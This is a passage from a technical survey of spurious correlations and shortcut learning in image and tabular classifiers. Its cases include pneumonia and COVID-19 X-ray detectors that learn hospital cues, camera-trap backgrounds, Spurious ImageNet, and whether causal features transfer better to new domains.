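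The researchers also tested IRM on a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. IRM raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, however, accuracy rose only from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance. The researchers created the environments by resampling the biographies so that 99% in one and 80% in the other fitted the stereotype. A developer with data from two hospitals usually can't arrange such a difference, and may not know whether one exists.

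### How far to trust the scores

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that methods which do best on one benchmark often do poorly on another. They proposed three conditions for a meaningful benchmark and concluded that some popular benchmarks don't meet them. They advise practitioners to choose a method based on its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

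Mahajan and colleagues found that group DRO's ranking varied across the standard benchmarks. It was the best method on CelebA, with 91.0%, but was 11 points worse than ERM on MultiNLI. If one's own data lack some feature combinations, following the advice of Bell and colleagues would also mean looking for a benchmark that lacks some.

Scores for the same method on the same benchmark also vary widely. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues, 62.3% for Mahajan and colleagues, 70.8% for Noohdani and colleagues, and 81.2% for Fazla and Hashemi, who gave the two kinds of bird equal weight. A method that beats ERM by 15 points in one paper may therefore score no higher than ERM does in another.

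The NICO++ score is the accuracy on the worst of 360 groups, some of which must be small. Two methods scored 33% in all three runs, as would happen if the worst group had three test images and the model got one right. CRM's 5-point lead over ERM is about as large as its standard error, so it isn't evidence that CRM is better.

Researchers can inflate scores further by choosing settings, such as the learning rate, on validation data that contain the missing combination. Choosing checkpoints by test accuracy, as Uselis and colleagues did, creates the same problem. Suppose five settings do equally well on the seen groups, but their accuracy on the missing group varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Choosing the setting with the highest accuracy on the missing group then gives a score about 12 points higher, on average, than choosing using only the seen groups.

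In Mahajan and colleagues' results, the two NICO++ columns differ only in whether the validation data contain the missing combinations. No method's score changed by more than 3 points between them, and some scores rose while others fell. This is a weak test, because the 23 missing combinations make up only 6% of the groups in the validation average and so had little influence on the choice of settings.

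Grunenwald and colleagues chose IRM's penalty strength by accuracy on data with the correlation reversed, so the effect could have been larger in their study. In most cases the four strengths gave similar results, so this choice doesn't explain IRM's biggest gains. But in one case accuracy ranged from 61.2% to 80.6% depending on the strength, and a developer without reversed data would have had no good way to choose.

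## Observations from real-world data

In real-world data, features are correlated because of where animals live, how hospitals work and what people choose to photograph. Researchers usually notice that a model does worse on data from a new setting and then look for the cause.

### Camera traps

A camera trap is a fixed camera that heat or motion triggers. Beery and colleagues collected 57,868 pictures from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest and trained an image network to name 15 kinds of animal at ten of the locations. They tested it on pictures from the same ten locations taken on other days, and on pictures from nine new locations. These are the error rates:

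| Input | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. But each camera had its own mix of species, so the background helped to predict the animal in training. Cropping out most of the background reduced the gap from 22 percentage points to 11, as one would expect if the network had relied on the background.

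The evidence isn't conclusive, because cropping also lowered the error rate at familiar locations, perhaps by making the animals larger in the picture. The relative increase in errors at new locations was even greater with cropping. Lighting and camera angle also differ between cameras.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. They evaluated their neural networks by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with the disease gets a higher score than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

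A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two sources combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. Its AUC in Indiana was 0.815, so despite the drop from the combined figure, it ranked patients there at least as well as those from either training source.

The combined score was so high because pneumonia rates differed between the hospitals. In about 73% of the pairs of X-rays used to calculate it, the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without is from NIH, so a model can rank the pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

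Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It relied partly on metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image, but removing the tokens would have done little to hide the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

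To test whether pneumonia detectors exploit this, Zech and colleagues varied the correlation. They drew 10,000 patients from each source and changed how the pneumonia cases were split between the two, keeping the overall rate at 5%:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC on both sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
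| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

This is better evidence of a shortcut than the original comparison between hospitals, because the training sets were designed to differ only in how the disease was distributed. A stronger correlation clearly raised the score on the training sources. The harm in Indiana is less certain, since only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals are wide.

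No combination of hospital and diagnosis was missing, even in the most uneven training sets. But an X-ray alone often isn't enough to determine the diagnosis, so knowing the hospital improves predictions on the pooled data, as knowing the colour does in Colored MNIST. The meaning of the label also varied between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, a report counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

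### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a similar training collection, which has the same structure as the grid of cows and camels:

| | Scientific publications and websites | NIH hospital |
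|---|---|---|
| **COVID-19** | 408 X-rays | missing |
| **No COVID-19** | missing | 112,120 X-rays |

The networks did very well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler networks had the same problem. The original networks also had it when DeGrave and colleagues counted patients as positive only if a radiologist saw signs of COVID-19 in their X-rays.

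DeGrave and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. The maps often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative X-rays changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the networks did use the markers.

The rules "classify by disease" and "classify by source" both fit this training set. If a model uses the source, it is because the data lacks the information needed to distinguish the two rules. Methods that remove all information about the source can't help, because they would also remove the information about the diagnosis.

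The Spanish data had a similar flaw, although all of it came from one region. The positive and negative X-rays were from separate collections, and networks trained on them also did badly on the other dataset. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) looks for such flaws in the data themselves. It reports that differences in sharpness and contrast reveal the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely accessible collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts.

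Testing at another hospital doesn't reveal every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in patients' positioning between positive and negative X-rays in both of their datasets. A network that relies on positioning would therefore keep some of its accuracy in the external test without detecting the disease.

### More recent X-ray models

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The convolutional network's average AUC over the eight findings that both datasets label fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. Its average over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. A likely reason is that five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels, whereas software had extracted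 the NIH labels from written reports.

The models' yes-or-no answers transferred much less well. With the threshold chosen on NIH data, the convolutional network detected 42% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lungs) at NIH but only about one of 121 at Stanford. It still ranked Stanford's patients well for edema, with an AUC above 0.82, but its scores were too low for the NIH threshold. Choosing a new threshold on labelled local X-rays might correct much of this without retraining. A large drop in detection at a new hospital is therefore not by itself evidence that a model learned the wrong feature.

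Some known shortcuts are hard to measure in newer models. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, so a network can learn to detect the drain and then miss untreated patients. An earlier network had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on the features of MedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images and reports. Its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap.

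This doesn't prove that the newer model relies less on drains. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the X-rays without pneumothorax by whether they showed a drain, so a classifier that detected only drains would score 0.5 in both groups, with no gap between them. The drain labels are also unreliable. Software assigned them for the X-rays without pneumothorax, and it missed a drain in three of the five that the researchers inspected.

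Editing an X-ray gives more direct evidence. *RoentMod* (2025) describes an image generator that adds a single disease to a normal X-ray. In every model tested, adding one disease changed the predictions for all the other diseases. Ark+ showed the least shortcut use of the foundation models, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for other findings by 20 to 58 percentiles. Some of these changes may be justified because certain diseases occur together, and the generator may also have changed more than the requested disease.

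### Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched for shortcuts in ImageNet's 1,000 classes without choosing the features in advance. For each class, they split a trained network's score into components that vary across the training pictures. One component for "hummingbird" responds to bird feeders. For ten components per class, a person then looked at the pictures that activated each component most and a synthetic picture optimised to activate it. A second person checked the results, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

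For 100 of these features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 real photographs that contain the feature but not the object, such as a feeder without a hummingbird. The result is Spurious ImageNet. A model's score for a class is the probability that it considers a real hummingbird picture more likely to be a hummingbird than one of these photographs. A perfect model scores 1. The table shows average scores for two network designs:

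| Training data | ConvNeXt-L | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with 1,000 classes | 0.803 | 0.850 |
| ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, then fine-tuning on the 1,000 | 0.910 | 0.917 |
| ImageNet with about 21,000 classes only | 0.943 | 0.931 |

Pretraining on captioned web pictures gave results similar to those in the middle row. Two classifiers built on CLIP scored 0.879 and 0.912. BEiT-L, the best 1,000-class classifier in the main comparison, scored 0.921.

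The hummingbird class shows why adding classes can help. About 15% of its training pictures clearly show a feeder and another 15% show part of one, while no other class contains these feeders. The rule "hummingbird if there is a feeder" misses most hummingbirds, but "hummingbird if there is a hummingbird or a feeder" fits all the training pictures. Under the one-feature assumption, the data rule out the feeder rule, so relying on feeders is a failure of learning. Without that assumption, it is a failure of information, because the data don't rule out the "or" rule. The larger version of ImageNet has a separate class for bird feeders, whose pictures contradict the "or" rule.

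The larger version also has a class for flags, but that didn't always solve the problem. Models fine-tuned from the larger version still often mistook an American flag for a flagpole.

After identifying a spurious component, one can subtract its positive contribution from the class score without retraining. This raised the score of the network used in the search from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered its ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 points. Most larger models improved much less. For example, one of the CLIP classifiers rose from 0.912 to 0.914.

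These scores are useful for comparing models but don't measure how often such errors happen, because Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four chosen classifiers got it wrong in the expected way.

### Whether causal features transfer better

If models fail because they rely on the wrong features, they might transfer better when they use only the causes of what they predict. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* on 16 tasks with tabular data, such as predicting a person's income, diabetes or risk of dying in hospital. Each task's data divides naturally into domains, such as US states or racial groups, and the models had to make predictions for a domain absent from training.

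The researchers used published research and expert advice to sort the features. For diabetes, they classed education and past smoking as causal. Obesity was "arguably causal", since it contributes to diabetes but treatment with insulin can also increase weight. High blood pressure was "anti-causal", because diabetes raises the risk of it. The sets differed greatly in size:

| Task | All features | Causal and arguably causal | Causal only |
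|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models, using many learning methods for each set of features. In all 16 tasks, the best models with all features were at least as accurate, within the margin of error, as the best models with only causal features, both in the training domains and in the new domain. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label.

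In seven tasks, the causal models also lost significantly more accuracy in the new domain. They lost less only for hospital mortality, where they predicted the most common label for nearly everyone. In all five tasks that had anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain.

Methods designed to find stable relations didn't help. On the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and REx did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of six tasks.

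Nastl and Hardt also checked whether a few wrong decisions about features could explain the result, by removing causal features one at a time and trying 500 random feature sets for each task. The one exception was a task about whether students answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new domain. But the skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so this exception isn't evidence in favour of causal features.

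### Why causal features did worse

The theory behind causal prediction makes a promise about the worst case. If the data include all the causes of $Y$, and the mechanism producing $Y$ stays the same, then the causal rule is the solution of

$$\min_f \; \sup_{Q} \; \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(Y, f(X))\big],$$

where $Q$ ranges over every distribution one could produce by intervening on the features, however drastically. A rule can be best in this sense and still be worse in every domain that anyone encounters. In Colored MNIST, for example, the colour rule remains the better choice until the colour's reliability falls below the digit's 75%.

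The shifts in these 16 tasks may have been too mild to make the spurious correlations harmful. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks for testing models on new domains have this problem. Nastl and Hardt agree that causal features perform better only when the shift is strong, and they found the same in simulations. But they object that people recommend causal methods for ordinary data, where such shifts seem uncommon.

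The researchers may also have misjudged which features are causal. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the supposedly causal features, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among the features whose relation to the label changed most between domains, while many supposedly non-causal features had a nearly constant relation to it. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the features were misclassified or that unmeasured variables interfered.

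This helps to explain the result, but it is less useful as a defence of causal feature selection. Developers would have to choose features with the same kind of incomplete knowledge. If researchers stop calling a feature causal whenever its relation to the label changes, no experiment could show that causal features transfer badly. Real causes can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved learning in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

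Unmeasured causes are probably a large part of the explanation. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) consider a hidden variable that affects both the features and the outcome and whose distribution differs between environments. In one of their simulations, the outcome rises with a feature inside every environment, but environments with high values of the feature have low outcomes overall. A regression on the pooled data therefore got the direction wrong, and so did IRM, V-REx and group DRO. Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden variable improved the predictions, although that feature didn't cause the outcome.

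### When a spurious feature is worth using

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, give a small example of how discarding a non-causal feature can cost accuracy. The outcome $Y$ has two causes, but only $C_2$ is in the data. A third variable, $X$, has no effect on $Y$ but reflects the missing cause $C_1$, as a laboratory value might reflect an unmeasured condition:

$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \varepsilon_Y, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \varepsilon_X.$$

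The two causes and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from the observed cause alone is $C_2$. Its error is $C_1 + \varepsilon_Y$, so its mean squared error is 2.

With $X$ available, one can calculate $X + C_2 = C_1 + \varepsilon_X$, a noisy measurement of the missing cause. Half of this sum is the best estimate of $C_1$, and the prediction becomes $1.5\,C_2 + 0.5\,X$. The mean squared error falls to 1.5. If both rules stay fixed while the data change, their errors are:

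| Change after training | Using $C_2$ only | Using $C_2$ and $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Noise of variance 1 added to $X$ | 2 | 1.75 |
| Noise of variance 16 added to $X$ | 2 | 5.5 |
| $C_1$ higher by 4 on average | 18 | 5.5 |
| $X$ alone higher by 4 on average | 2 | 5.5 |

Extra noise in $X$ with variance $v$ adds $0.25v$ to the error, so using $X$ reduces the error only if $v$ is below 2. When the missing cause changes, the rule with only the observed cause does much worse because its input doesn't reflect the change. Whether to use $X$ therefore depends on what changes and by how much.

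Zuo and Wang's method, environment-adaptive covariate selection, chooses features separately for each new environment. It first fits a predictor for each set of features on the pooled training data. It then uses the training environments to learn which set works best given summaries of the input data, such as variances and correlations. In a new environment, it needs only unlabelled inputs to calculate these summaries and choose a predictor. In the example, noise of variance 16 raises the variance of $X$ from 3 to 19, which is a clear sign that $X$ should be dropped.

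This stops working in the last two rows of the table. The inputs look exactly the same in both cases, with the average of $X$ rising by 4 and the distribution otherwise unchanged, but $X$ should be kept in the first case and dropped in the second. Zuo and Wang show that no summary of unlabelled inputs is enough in such situations, so the choice requires labels or outside knowledge.

The method did better than any fixed set of features in simulations and in two applications, although the gains were small in one of them, predicting income from census data. Like IRM, it needs suitably varied training environments. For this method, the link between $X$ and the missing cause must sometimes break across those environments.

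### Inferring the cause of a failure

Researchers have to infer why a model fails on real data, and the tools they use, commonly saliency maps, are imperfect. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, the convolutional network's maps peaked inside the area outlined by radiologists in 57.5% of findings at Stanford, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark a single point.

The maps were also a poor way to identify wrong answers. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the most plausible maps, those most concentrated on the chest, reduced this to 50.3%. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced it to 42.1%. On the NIH data, selecting by plausible maps slightly raised the share of false findings. Maps can help researchers choose what to test, as they did for DeGrave and colleagues, but the stronger evidence in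 that study came from swapping the markers.

Locations usually differ in several ways at once. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, attribute sharp drops in accuracy in new regions both to unfamiliar backgrounds and to species absent from training. *WildIng* (2026) evaluates animal recognition on pictures from the African savanna and the American Southwest, which differ in both vegetation and animal classes. A model's lower accuracy on the other continent doesn't by itself show how much of the drop is due to a spurious correlation.

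Researchers can also completely overlook a difference in their data. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from its inpatient X-rays with 100% accuracy. They noticed only after looking through the images that the two departments used different manufacturers' scanners and that the emergency department stored its images with inverted colours. Pneumonia was more common on the inpatient wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8%, so even a model for a single hospital could learn to predict pneumonia from these differences.

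The published cases aren't a random sample. DeGrave and colleagues studied COVID-19 detectors because their training data were close to the worst case, and Neuhaus and colleagues selected photographs that classifiers got wrong. Such studies can establish that a shortcut exists, but not how common it is among deployed models.

Average scores can understate the problem of spurious correlations. Across many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate on shifted data, which people often take as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched the shifted test sets for groups of related examples on which models that did better on familiar data did worse. Some of the groups it found contained more than half of a test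 set.
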